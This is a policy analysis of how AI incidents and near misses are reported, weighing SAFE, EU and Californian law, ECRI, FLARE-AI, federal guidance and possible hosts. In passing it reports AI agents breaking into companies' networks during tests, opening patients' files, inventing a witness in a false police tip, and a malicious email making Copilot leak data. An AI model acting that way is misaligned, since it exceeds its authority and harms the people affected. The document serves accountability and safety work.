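The 30-day public report makes the problem worse. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, describes it as something the organisation itself publishes, "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints". A member that follows the timetable would therefore keep its identity confidential for only a month, while one that prefers silence could cite a legal constraint. This matters less for a break-in, since the victim already knows and may speak publicly. But if nobody outside the company has noticed a near miss, the prospect of publishing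 could stop the company from reporting it at all. SAFE could avoid this by exempting near misses from the public report and publishing only the lessons, which the words "when appropriate" seem to allow.

### Governments as observers

Government agencies could take part in SAFE only as "non-controlling observers". They could not set its rules, decide what it investigates or use it to order a member to make repairs. It is unclear who would act if an influential member ignored a recommendation. The alliance cannot fine anyone, and its harshest penalty is probably expulsion, which would also end reports from that member.

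Aviation's experience supports keeping enforcers at a distance, but it does not rule out government control, because NASA, which runs aviation's reporting system, is a government agency. Much also depends on what observers would see. If they could read the confidential reports, members might fear that the information would reach enforcement agencies. If they saw only the published guidance, they would learn little more than the public.

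The foundation recommends independent governance and wants no single vendor or part of the industry to control the findings. That would be an important safeguard in an alliance founded by Nvidia, which sells chips and AI software. Nvidia also has a political aim. Mark Weatherford, its head of cybersecurity policy, linked the alliance's origins to discussion in Washington of new AI laws and said Nvidia was trying to "get in front of this conversation", according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). A company can want both better security and lighter regulation, but lawmakers should be wary of treating an untested scheme as a reason to delay a reporting law.

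### The missing developers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not members of the alliance when it proposed SAFE. *NVIDIA's Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* (Muncaster, 2026) had noted their absence the day after the alliance launched. OpenAI and Anthropic were running the agents in most of the cases disclosed in 2026, and SAFE could not have required a report from either company.

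Members could fill part of the gap. Many of them presumably use models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and SAFE's rules would apply to those models too. A bank could report that a Claude model had tried to open accounts it was not supposed to see. But the summer's break-ins began in tests run by or for the developers, where no customer was present to report them.

When asked in October why OpenAI was not a member, Weatherford said that several big companies had not signed up and that the Linux Foundation was vetting "hundreds and hundreds" of applicants. He did not say that OpenAI was among the applicants. OpenAI and Google both signed the open letter in support of open-source AI that led to the alliance, so OpenAI does not oppose the group's wider cause.

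### What has happened since August

SAFE was still a draft in the autumn of 2026. *TechRound interviews Secure.com CEO on the future of AI security*, a page on a security vendor's website, said in August that SAFE had no launch date and no way to file a report. In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as its current request for comments. The alliance does not appear to have published a revised draft or opened the exchange by November. Around the start of that month, Hal Lonas, chief technology officer of the identity-checking company Trulioo, told IT Brew that the information sharing that security professionals are used to was "just not there" for AI.

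Anyone can comment on the draft on GitHub, a site for sharing code, but the response is hard to judge. Soriano made the remark about "very little pushback" in the week of publication, before most people could have read the draft closely.

The alliance has changed more than its proposal has. Amazon joined on the day the draft came out, and by 9 October the Linux Foundation was running the alliance. Tech.eu counted more than 100 companies on the alliance's website at that point, so membership had not yet obviously grown despite the queue of applicants. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were still not members.

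Three of those four have been discussing standards of their own. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American standards body, either a public-private partnership or an industry regulator under federal oversight. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been in talks since then. Lehane wrote in September that OpenAI would help build a voluntary scheme "with or without government support", to complement federal rules. A month later he told journalists in Singapore that OpenAI also supported laws on incident reporting, but he did not commit the company to a deadline for notifying anyone. SAFE has published deadlines but does not include the main frontier developers, who are still discussing a scheme and have not agreed on any deadlines.

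## The case for open reporting by deployers, users and outsiders

Reporting laws and industry exchanges rely mainly on companies to report their own systems' failures, and most keep the full reports from the public. Supporters of open reporting want anyone who sees an AI system fail to be able to report it, and the public to be able to read at least a summary.

One reason for open reporting is that many failures appear only in use. *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a brief from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, argues that the most serious risks often emerge only after release, and that private companies hold most of the information about what happens then. Social media companies, for example, had no duty to monitor or report harm systematically, so policymakers learned of the problems once there was a crisis.

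People affected by a failure also have a fair claim to be told about it. A patient whose file an AI agent has opened can watch for fraud only if somebody tells them, and some organisations in 2026 waited months to be notified. Keeping reports confidential also gives developers a great deal of control over what the public learns, including when people are debating whether a product is safe enough to release.

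"Open" can describe who may report or who may read the reports. Accepting reports from anyone brings in witnesses a developer might otherwise never hear from. Publishing the reports lets outsiders check what the developer did next. Many existing systems do one without the other.

### What each party can see

In a hospital that uses AI to decide which emergency patients to treat first, a nurse might realise that a patient the system classed as a "minor complaint" is having a heart attack. The developer may see nothing unusual in its logs, because the system gave a clear answer in the right format. The hospital knows how it connected the system to its patient records, but only the developer can examine how it trained the model and what it changed in the last update.

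*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes the information an investigator would need. Developers and deployers hold records of an agent's inputs, actions and written reasoning, as well as documents about its design. Users may be the only ones who know which accounts they let the agent use, how they had set up their browser or what other software was on their computer.

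Sometimes the developer has no record. Ezell and colleagues note that Anthropic normally kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic let approved customers opt out of routine storage. A hospital that reported a fault after six weeks might have the only remaining record of it.

If the hospital ran an open-weight model, which anybody can download, the developer would never have had a copy. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, therefore want reporting to cover the whole chain from developer to deployer. They were summarising a memo on New York's RAISE Act for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto had shown that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapted as it spread. Such a worm might never use a frontier developer's servers.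 Matias and Zhang also think rules should depend on how autonomously a system works, where people use it and what tools it has, rather than on how much computing power was used to train it.

Outsiders can find a fault without being able to explain it. In 2025, researchers discovered that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential information. They told Microsoft, which fixed the flaw. But the public notices left out why the assistant had complied, so other companies could not tell whether their own assistants had the same weakness.

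A user who complains to OpenAI can attach the conversation's ID, which lets the company find the matching logs. Only OpenAI then has both the user's account and the logs.

### Deployers and the public under existing law

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident with a high-risk system to immediately tell the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the national authority. If the deployer cannot reach the provider, it must itself follow the reporting rules in Article 73.

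Article 26 also covers some events that have hurt nobody. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and stop using the system. The nurse's discovery could trigger this duty even though the provider would have no serious incident to report. But the hospital would first have to decide that the system itself was at fault, and then stop using it, which gives a busy emergency department a strong reason to treat the error as a one-off. The article does not require anyone to tell the patient about the error.

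Like the Act's other high-risk requirements, this duty starts in December 2027 at the earliest.

California takes reports from the public through the same mechanism as reports from developers and asks for the same brief details, including why the event qualifies. A customer is unlikely to know whether a model's deception materially increased catastrophic risk, so the channel suits a developer's employee better than an ordinary user.

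### Public databases

Anyone can read the AI Incident Database or contribute to it. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) recalls starting work on it in late 2018 because companies kept repeating one another's mistakes. The database had 1,597 incidents by 27 July 2026, up from 547 in September 2023. McGregor says that the OECD's common reporting framework builds partly on the database's work, and that The Guardian used its analysis in reporting on deepfake fraud.

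He had also hoped that companies and governments would contribute their own records, but eight years later they mostly have not. He blames companies' fear of lawsuits and advises governments to start with security incidents, where they already have experience collecting reports.

Without those contributions, the database still depends on news coverage, which rarely explains the technical cause of a failure. One entry attributes a chatbot's offensive remarks about minorities to "distributional bias", a problem with the data. Ezell and colleagues point out that better information might show whether the developer's instructions to the people rating the chatbot's answers had also contributed. News coverage of near misses is even sparser, because a nurse who catches an error in time seldom makes the news. The 2024 memo for the Federation of American Scientists described such databases as more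 suitable for public accountability than for government use.

The OECD's mostly automated tracker covers far more news than the AI Incident Database, but both rely on the press. The OECD's tracker added about 330 reports a month in 2025, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. The AI Incident Database has grown by about 31 incidents a month since September 2023.

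In his August 2026 article *AI near misses*, Tsipursky proposes a public register for Australia that would not depend on journalists. Companies and public agencies would report events that revealed a recurring fault, threatened an important right or service, affected many people or exposed a serious weakness. He gives the example of a benefits system that wrongly flags hundreds of applications before staff intervene. Each public entry would explain what the system was for, how it failed, who or what prevented worse harm, what the organisation changed and whether the fault came back. Regulators could receive a fuller confidential report. Australia's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests models and supports regulators, would keep the register.

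The register would be open to readers, but it would still rely on organisations to report themselves. Tsipursky would give credit for prompt reports and impose tougher consequences for concealment. He also wants the entries to help small organisations see which vendors' claims deserve scrutiny. But his list of what an entry would contain includes only the type of organisation using the system, so a council choosing software might not learn which product had failed.

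### Health care

Reporting by deployers is further along in American health care. ECRI (2026), a patient-safety nonprofit, has run a free, confidential channel for reporting problems with medical devices since 1972. In August 2026 it added a channel for reporting AI problems, which covers wrong outputs and unsafe behaviour whether or not they reached a patient.

ECRI's clinicians and engineers triage and investigate every report, then tell the sender what they found, whereas ASRS analysts cannot check a pilot's report with anyone else. If ECRI finds a hazard, it issues a report advising manufacturers, health care providers and regulators. The sender's report stays confidential, but the developer does not decide whether it is investigated. ECRI therefore meets one of the main demands of open reporting without publishing individual cases.

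ECRI announced the expansion along with a survey of 124 people, most of them responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the previous year, 31 per cent had come across an AI output they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34 per cent had not, and 35 per cent were unsure. Nine per cent, or about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

These figures cannot show how often medical AI fails. The announcement does not explain how ECRI chose the respondents or how many people declined to answer. Many respondents look for errors as part of their job, and people who have seen a problem may be more willing to answer. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points around the 31 per cent. The survey also did not count how many AI outputs were correct. The share who were unsure is still worrying,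 since a hospital can only report an error that somebody recognises.

### Flaw reports from outside researchers

Outside researchers often find a weakness before it causes an incident. Longpre and others argued for better third-party disclosure in 2025, and *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the reporting tool that followed. The paper defines a flaw broadly, as conditions or behaviour that allow a system to violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A flaw need not have harmed anyone, so the term covers many of the causes of near misses.

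Longpre and colleagues examined 12 existing reporting systems, run by developers, security organisations and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts. Only three of the 12 allowed anonymous reports, while nine allowed public disclosure. One of OpenAI's forms had seven fields and another organisation's had 53. Researchers who found a flaw affecting several developers didn't know where to send it, and often had to fill in a separate form for each developer. Longpre's team found little evidence that developers passed such reports on to competitors.

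Their tool lets somebody write one report and send it to several developers, security agencies and databases. It has six compulsory questions and up to 30 in total, and it works like this:

1. The reporter says whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. In the last case the tool stops the normal process and directs the person to the right authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal.
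2. The earlier answers determine which further questions appear, such as the model's version and how the reporter gained access to it.
3. The tool produces a report in a standard format that other organisations' software can read.
4. The reporter can keep the report or choose who should receive it.

Developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the form's design. Security researchers tried early versions with flaws they had already found, and their comments led to changes. These trials show that experts could use the form, but not that more people will report flaws or that developers will fix them sooner. The team leaves those questions to future research.

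| System | Who can report | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anybody, mostly from news coverage | Accepted incidents |
| California's public channel | Anybody, but only critical safety incidents | An anonymised annual report from 2027, if Cal OES includes them |
| ECRI's network | Health care staff and organisations | General findings on hazards |
| FLARE-AI | Anybody who finds a flaw | Whatever the reporter or recipients publish |
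| Tsipursky's proposed register | Organisations that use AI | A standard summary of each case |

### What company filings leave out

Companies listed on American stock exchanges must already publish regular reports for investors. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) tested whether these reports are a useful source on AI failures. They took 1,389 incidents dated 2019 to 2026 from the AI Incident Database and matched 307 of them to 21 listed American companies. They then searched each company's annual reports, quarterly reports and notices of major events from the 12 months after each incident.

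| Closest mention in the filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about a similar technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Three of the seven disclosed cases involved General Motors, two involved Meta, and Zillow and Tesla had one each. Zillow reported charges of about $304 million for closing a business that bought and sold homes with the help of an algorithm. General Motors reported a $478 million adjustment for restructuring Cruise, its driverless car business. Companies disclosed most of the others because of lawsuits or official investigations. None of the 57 incidents involving generative AI errors was among the seven.

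Chincholikar and Chawla checked their search by reading every relevant filing for 40 of the undisclosed incidents, and found nothing they had missed. A second reader disagreed with how they classified all three legal cases, so the true total could be as low as five, which would hardly change the result.

The study does not show that companies broke the law. They generally have to tell investors only what a reasonable investor would consider important, and many of these incidents probably cost too little to qualify. The study also did not cover press releases, company blogs or calls with investors, so a company may have explained an incident fully there. Four companies account for more than three-quarters of the sample, which excludes private companies such as OpenAI.

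The study also cannot measure how much companies conceal, because every incident in it was already public. But it suggests that investor reports are a poor substitute for a safety reporting system. A near miss usually costs a company less than an incident, so it would be even less likely to appear in those reports.

### Weak and unverified reports

Opening a system to everybody would bring in many reports of little value. A user might report a wrong restaurant address with as much urgency as a wrong drug dose. Suppose a system receives 1,000 reports a month, of which 20 describe serious near misses. If screening questions flagged 90 per cent of the serious reports and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the rest, staff would have 116 reports to read closely instead of 1,000. Those would include 18 of the serious ones, but the other two would be left in the general pile. Screening also depends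 on reporters recognising how serious an event is, which will be difficult for people like the 35 per cent in ECRI's survey.

Repeated reports can help show whether a fault is local. If 40 hospitals describe the same error, the cause probably isn't peculiar to one of them. Staff reading the reports can recognise the pattern only if the reports show that the hospitals used the same version of the system, but Longpre and colleagues found that most current forms ask for little more than the model's name.

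False reports are harder to deal with, because a user may blame the model for their own mistake and a competitor could invent a failure. Even honest readers can disagree about which company an event concerns. A second reader repeated the securities study's matching for 80 incidents chosen because they were difficult, and picked a different company in 14 of them. A public register that named companies would need to allow corrections and distinguish allegations from confirmed findings.

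ECRI investigates a hazard before warning anyone about it. A recipient of open reports about AI should do the same. The reports can reveal that something may have gone wrong, but the recipient would often need the developer's logs to investigate. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers keep complete records for an initial period and give them to investigators on request. If a developer refused, the recipient could publish the claim only as unconfirmed, or not at all.

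### Flaws that attackers could use

Publishing a flaw before the developer has fixed it could help an attacker. Security researchers usually tell the software's maker first and wait, often for 90 days, before publishing. A central store of unfixed flaws would also be a target, so the tool that Longpre and colleagues built stores no reports by default. Every recipient the reporter chooses will still hold a copy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests that recipients subscribe only to relevant subjects, which would reduce the number of copies. Meta, for example, would receive reports about its Llama 3.3 model.

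Delayed publication is harder to manage for AI. The same flaw may affect several developers' models, so publishing after the first repair could leave the others exposed, while waiting for the slowest developer could delay publication indefinitely. A fixed deadline puts pressure on slow developers, provided that all of them heard about the flaw at the start. Open-weight models are harder still, because a developer can release a corrected version but cannot make everyone who downloaded the old one replace it. Recipients also need to know when a researcher plans to publish, but in the survey of 12 reporting systems, only Google and CERT, a centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, asked for this information.

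Many near misses contain nothing that an attacker could use. A hospital could publish an account of how a nurse caught an AI system's misjudgment of a heart attack as soon as it had removed the patient's details. Even when there is good reason to keep a flaw secret, that does not justify leaving its victims uninformed. A developer can tell a hospital that an agent has opened its patients' files, and which ones, months before it is safe to publish how the agent got in.

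## Who should receive the reports

Existing laws and proposals name a NASA-like body, a state disaster agency, a European regulator, an industry group and a public database as recipients for reports. Before reporting a near miss to any of them, a nurse, a researcher or a developer's engineer has good reason to ask who will read the report and what that reader could do with it.

Wei and Heim break the design of a reporting system into seven choices. The table applies them to ASRS and to California's SB 53.

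| Choice | Options | ASRS | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning or accountability | Learning | Mostly accountability |
| Senders and recipient | Users, victims, staff, companies, governments and others | Aviation staff to NASA | Frontier developers and the public to Cal OES |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety | Safety and security |
| How far the risk went | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Hazards and near misses | Mostly harm |
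| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory for developers |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential, then anonymous | Confidential |
| What follows | Information sharing, disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Alerts and a public database | A yearly summary, and penalties for failing to report |

A "situation" here is a hazard that has reached the outside world, such as a faulty triage system that a hospital has started to use.

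A reporting system's goal limits most of its other design choices. To hold companies responsible, an agency needs to know who did what and needs penalties for those who stay silent. To learn, it needs people to describe their own mistakes, including ones nobody else noticed. Wei and Heim looked at nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, railways, workplace safety and health care, and concluded that systems with both goals are rare. They warn against combinations such as a voluntary channel that leads straight to a regulator, which would not work if people feared a fine. They suggest separate systems, such as a confidential one for learning and another in which complaints from the public can lead to an audit.

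NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May workshop, makes a similar distinction. It treats information sharing as a continuing exchange for prevention among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, and incident reporting as formal notice to a designated government body.

Regulators can still run voluntary systems. Wei and Heim count at least eight that the FAA operates for pilots, dispatchers, technicians and other staff, although pilots would not use its first one in 1975. The FAA now works in an industry with decades of experience with protected reporting, but an AI regulator would start without that experience.

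The case studies also suggest that one recipient is seldom enough. American aviation collects reports of an estimated 91 per cent of collisions between aircraft and wildlife. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of all the reports and added detail to another 7 per cent that others had already sent. Similarly, if an AI agent breaks into a hospital's records, the developer, the testing firm and the hospital may each know a different part of what happened.

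### Four tests for a host

Pilots accepted NASA as the recipient of their safety reports because it could not punish them. An agency that cannot fine an AI developer can still hurt it by cancelling a contract or giving its report to a prosecutor, so a good recipient would have none of these powers.

Some proposals would give the host more power. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency could coordinate an emergency response and would have the authority to obtain the information it needed to find the cause. Before release, each developer would have to explain in a document why its system did not threaten national security. An incident would be "any event which weakens a claim" in that document, which would include many near misses.

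This is a good argument for an agent that is still loose on other people's computers, because somebody has to be able to stop it. It is weaker for a close call that ended a month ago, where the useful information is what the engineers were thinking. The two kinds of event may need different recipients.

Whoever receives the reports needs enough technical competence to separate the serious ones from the trivial ones and ask good questions. ASRS analysts know aviation, and an AI analyst would similarly have to be able to read an agent's logs and understand how the developer had set up the test. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* explains that AI systems may produce different outputs under similar conditions, so investigators often cannot repeat an event to check a report.

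The host must also be legally able to keep reports secret. With so few frontier developers, removing a name does little to hide the source, and a promise from the staff offers little protection if a court, a legislator or a journalist can obtain the file. NASA avoids the problem by destroying the original report. A host for AI reports may want to keep its logs longer to compare them with later events, so it would depend more on the law.

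The host needs stable funding because a developer that submits an embarrassing report takes a risk immediately but benefits later, if at all. If the host closes in the meantime, its files pass to someone who may never have promised to keep them confidential. Croxton and colleagues estimate that a national hub would cost $10–25 million a year, which is small for a government, but the funding has to continue every year.

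### The federal guidance of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). American official documents now write "super intelligence", or SI, for AI. NIST took part through its AI centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The National Security Agency (NSA) is an intelligence agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps to protect civilian networks. The ten practices are voluntary and are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

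An "SI control incident" occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These must define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight, and can be "explicit or implicit". An "SI control near-miss" is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

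Neither definition mentions harm, so the federal terms don't match the usual ones. Suppose a developer is testing an agent that handles invoices.

| Event | Classified by harm | Under the federal guidance |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer finds that the test has an open internet connection and closes it before any agent uses it | Hazard | Probably a control near-miss |
| The agent sends a false invoice to a real company, whose spam filter stops it | Near miss | Control incident |
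| The company pays the false invoice | Harm | Control incident |

A near-miss under the federal guidance occurs one step earlier than a near-miss in aviation. In most of the near misses of 2026, an agent acted and something stopped the harm, so the guidance would class them as control incidents. The false tip to the Philadelphia police would probably also be a control incident, because inventing a witness surely broke an implicit limit.

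The word "uninstructed" excludes some dangerous events. If an attacker hides a command in an email and an agent obeys it, the agent counts as instructed under the guidance. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* distinguishes control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, which happen to a system. A single event can be both, as when an agent breaks into someone else's network.

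The last stage of the guidance covers reporting. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, an organisation should:

- meet its legal duties, including any duty to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA
- voluntarily share information about control incidents and near-misses with CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center
- give the public details, where appropriate, as early as feasible

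The guidance also has a practice on coordinating with affected parties, and it recommends that organisations create a channel for third parties to report incidents to them. The police in Philadelphia could have used such a channel if they had spotted the false tip first.

The Vanguard USA's account mentions no promise to keep the reports confidential. Even if the agencies made one, voluntary guidance could not override a court order or a public records law. A developer's lawyers would want to know which statute protected the report before sending it. They might also worry that public details would identify the developer, though the phrase "where appropriate" would allow a near miss to stay private.

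The guidance applies to testers as well as developers, so one event could produce two reports. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes a case in which Google's Gemini model broke into three companies during an outside lab's test. Google told the public almost two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it. Under the guidance, both Google and the lab could have reported the breach to CAISSI and the NSA, but neither would have had to. Fischer and Presta conclude that no federal law clearly requires such reports.

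### What NIST plans to do next

On 2 November, NIST followed the guidance with Internal Report 8621, which describes its 14 May workshop. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) says that more than 400 people from government, industry, universities and elsewhere took part. According to ExecutiveGov, the participants wanted common report formats, consistent terms and coordinated information sharing. They also discussed contracts that would require suppliers to notify their customers of incidents.

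The report describes future work and does not create a reporting channel. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, NIST intends to revise its main guide to handling cybersecurity incidents, possibly with a separate part on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. NIST also plans to set up a group for organisations to share lessons, and to study what AI incident reports should contain. Participants saw a conflict between keeping an agent's prompts and outputs for investigators and protecting the private information in them. NIST has set no deadlines for this work.

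A group that exchanges lessons could be the start of a confidential channel. But 400 people are too many to keep the original reports secret, so NIST would need a much smaller group to read them.

### The process assigned to Emil Michael

The White House is designing a separate process. In early October, President Trump named four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force, which has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it. The others are Emil Michael, who leads on technology at the Defense Department; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

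At the group's first meeting, on 15 October, Michael took charge of a committee on reporting and response. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* quotes the White House's description of his job, which includes developing "protocols and mechanisms for labs to provide early warnings and systemized notifications". The warnings and notifications would cover breaches, hacks, "jailbreaks" (ways of getting a model to ignore its restrictions) and other problems, which could include near misses, although the description doesn't mention them.

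Officials have given different accounts of whether reporting will be voluntary. About a week before the voluntary guidance came out, the task force called reporting a national security duty rather than a voluntary step, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays an Axios report. The day after the guidance, Clayton said the public wanted government to be "the cop on the beat" and pointed to the visa applications as a reason to consider mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing.

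By 12 November, Michael was reporting progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* adds that the group discussed how banks, energy companies and other critical businesses could report attacks without fearing legal consequences. On 3 December, officials met the companies that had signed the White House's voluntary AI accord and agreed dates for external auditors and internal controls. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) does not mention a reporting process in its summary of that meeting.

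So in early December the process appears to have had a designer but no published form, recipient or deadline. The task force's 120-day term ends in the first half of February 2027; the exact date depends on whether the term is counted from the task force's creation on 4 October or from its first meeting.

Michael has made it harder to present his process as a safe place to admit a mistake. In an interview with The Information (*Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*), he vowed to use executive powers, including export controls, against companies that do not cooperate with the government. A developer might report a serious breach to avoid those measures, but it would have less reason to volunteer a near miss that nobody outside had noticed, particularly to a group that includes the head of the FTC.

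If the task force creates another recipient, a developer in California could have to consider reporting a single event to CAISSI, the NSA, CISA, the task force and Cal OES. Hoefer argues that AI harms would be easier to deal with if everyone worked from a shared factual record. Five partial reports would make that record harder to assemble, unless the agencies used the same form and agreed who could see the answers.

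### Eight possible hosts

The table applies the four tests to eight hosts. Several entries are judgements, especially those on competence.

| Host | No power to punish | Technical competence | Legal secrecy | Stable funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Passes, but has close ties to the White House | Strong, with few staff | Unclear | Weak |
| NSA | Partly, as it belongs to the Defense Department | Strong on security | Strong | Strong |
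| CISA | Partly, with a mandatory rule pending | Strong on cyberattacks, weaker on models | Uncertain | Fairly strong |
| NASA-like body | Passes | Would have to recruit | Needs a statute | Needs a commitment from Congress |
| Cal OES | Partly, as the attorney general can seek penalties | Weak | Strong against public records requests | Fairly strong |
| EU AI Office | Fails | Fairly strong | Fairly strong | Fairly strong |
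| OECD | Passes | Weak on technical evidence | Untested | Depends on member governments |
| Industry exchange | Passes | Strong | Weak in court | Depends on members |

A lack of technical competence is the easiest failing to fix, because a host can hire or borrow engineers. Keeping reports secret usually requires a new law. A host that exists to enforce rules can't give up enforcement without becoming a different kind of body, but it can separate the staff who read near-miss reports from those who impose fines.

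CAISSI is the most obvious American candidate on paper. It knows AI, and NIST writes standards and cannot fine anyone. But the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported that the centre had no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. A reporting hub would use up all of that money even at the lowest estimate. The centre's director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and a replacement resigned after a few months. Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The centre has also stopped publishing its research.

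Some people think a closer connection to the White House could bring CAISSI more influence and money, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISSI more support. More money would solve the budget problem, but it would not reassure developers that a political appointee would never ask to see their reports. CAISSI would also need a statute specifying who could request them.

The NSA has the opposite strengths, a large permanent organisation and long practice in keeping secrets. But secrecy is useful here only if the lessons still become public. Classifying a report may protect the developer and leave every hospital using the same model uninformed. Many hospitals, and most foreign companies, would also hesitate to send reports to an American intelligence agency. The NSA (2026) did help write the October guidance, which anybody may share without restriction. That shows it can publish general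 advice, but it has yet to show that it can turn a confidential report into a public lesson.

CISA already has a public portal for voluntary reports. On 9 November the agency introduced a more detailed form, which should help staff recognise related attacks, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, argued for sharing by saying that "one organization's detection is another's protection". However, the form asks about malware, hacking, social engineering and insiders, so a report about an AI agent that invented a witness would be hard to fit in. CISA could add questions about AI fairly easily.

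CISA's legal position is less settled. A rule requiring critical infrastructure companies to report substantial incidents within 72 hours was still under White House review on 11 November. Once the rule takes effect, CISA will receive both compulsory and voluntary reports, and companies may not trust it to keep the two separate. A 2015 law that underpins the sharing of cybersecurity information between businesses and the government was also due to expire in December.

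Cal OES already receives reports by law and can keep them from the public, but its main work is responding to disasters. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Other developers have probably noticed the suit, although it is not evidence that anyone used a confidential report against OpenAI, since the attacks were public.

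Californian officials can reply that the state is acting because Washington has not. An expert panel convened by Governor Newsom has recommended reporting more incidents, cutting the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, and licensing independent auditors, who could supply some of the expertise Cal OES lacks. But the panel also wants officials to be able to order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous system. Giving Cal OES that power would make it less suitable for receiving near-miss reports, though more suitable for receiving emergency reports.

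In the clearest recent test of reporting to an enforcer, OpenAI told the EU AI Office about the Hugging Face breach, although it arguably had no duty to. Fischer and Presta report that the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. The breach was already public, so the office might have investigated anyway. Still, a company lawyer could reasonably conclude that a voluntary report is safe to send only when it is nearly complete. Waiting until then would delay the early warnings that other developers need.

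Supporters of the AI Office would argue that a host without enforcement powers has to accept whatever a developer chooses to disclose. OpenAI let outside researchers examine only part of what happened, and an enforcer can press for the rest. This argument is persuasive for a serious breach. For near misses, the office could pass reports to a separate team forbidden to share them with its investigators. The Commission has not said when OpenAI's German wiki report was made, which suggests that the office has made a reasonable start on secrecy.

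An international body would suit incidents that cross borders, such as an American company's agent reaching an Australian government portal. The OECD is a candidate because it cannot fine developers, and governments and researchers already use its definitions. But its incident tracker is based on news reports, and running it is very different from questioning an engineer about a log. China is not a member, so some important developers would be outside its reach. Supporters can point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has separate reporting systems for nuclear power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors. But that agency deals with a single technology and has specialists in it. The OECD would have to build similar expertise and persuade companies that member governments would not read the confidential files.

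An industry exchange has engineering expertise and cannot fine anyone, but courts could demand its records, and its largest corporate funder may expect some influence. SAFE's proposed independent governance might limit that influence, but the main frontier developers have not joined. They might find it easier to share reports with one another through the Frontier Model Forum, which several of them founded. Hospitals, banks and other deployers would then need another channel, because a group of developers is poorly placed to handle complaints about its own members.

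The NASA-like body would best address concerns about punishment, but it does not exist. NASA could rely on the FAA's promise of immunity, but no single American agency can make such a promise for the FTC, 50 state attorneys general and private plaintiffs. Supporters answer that Congress could create the body and the promise in the same law, and Representative Moran's bill already contains limits on how courts and regulators may use a report. Congress could also house the new body at NIST and borrow CAISI's engineers, as long as the body had its own budget and neither the White House nor any enforcement agency could open its files.

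## What protection reporters would get

Even a reporting body whose files no enforcement agency could open would need something to offer the people who write to it. Proposals for AI often promise "protection" without separating four different things:

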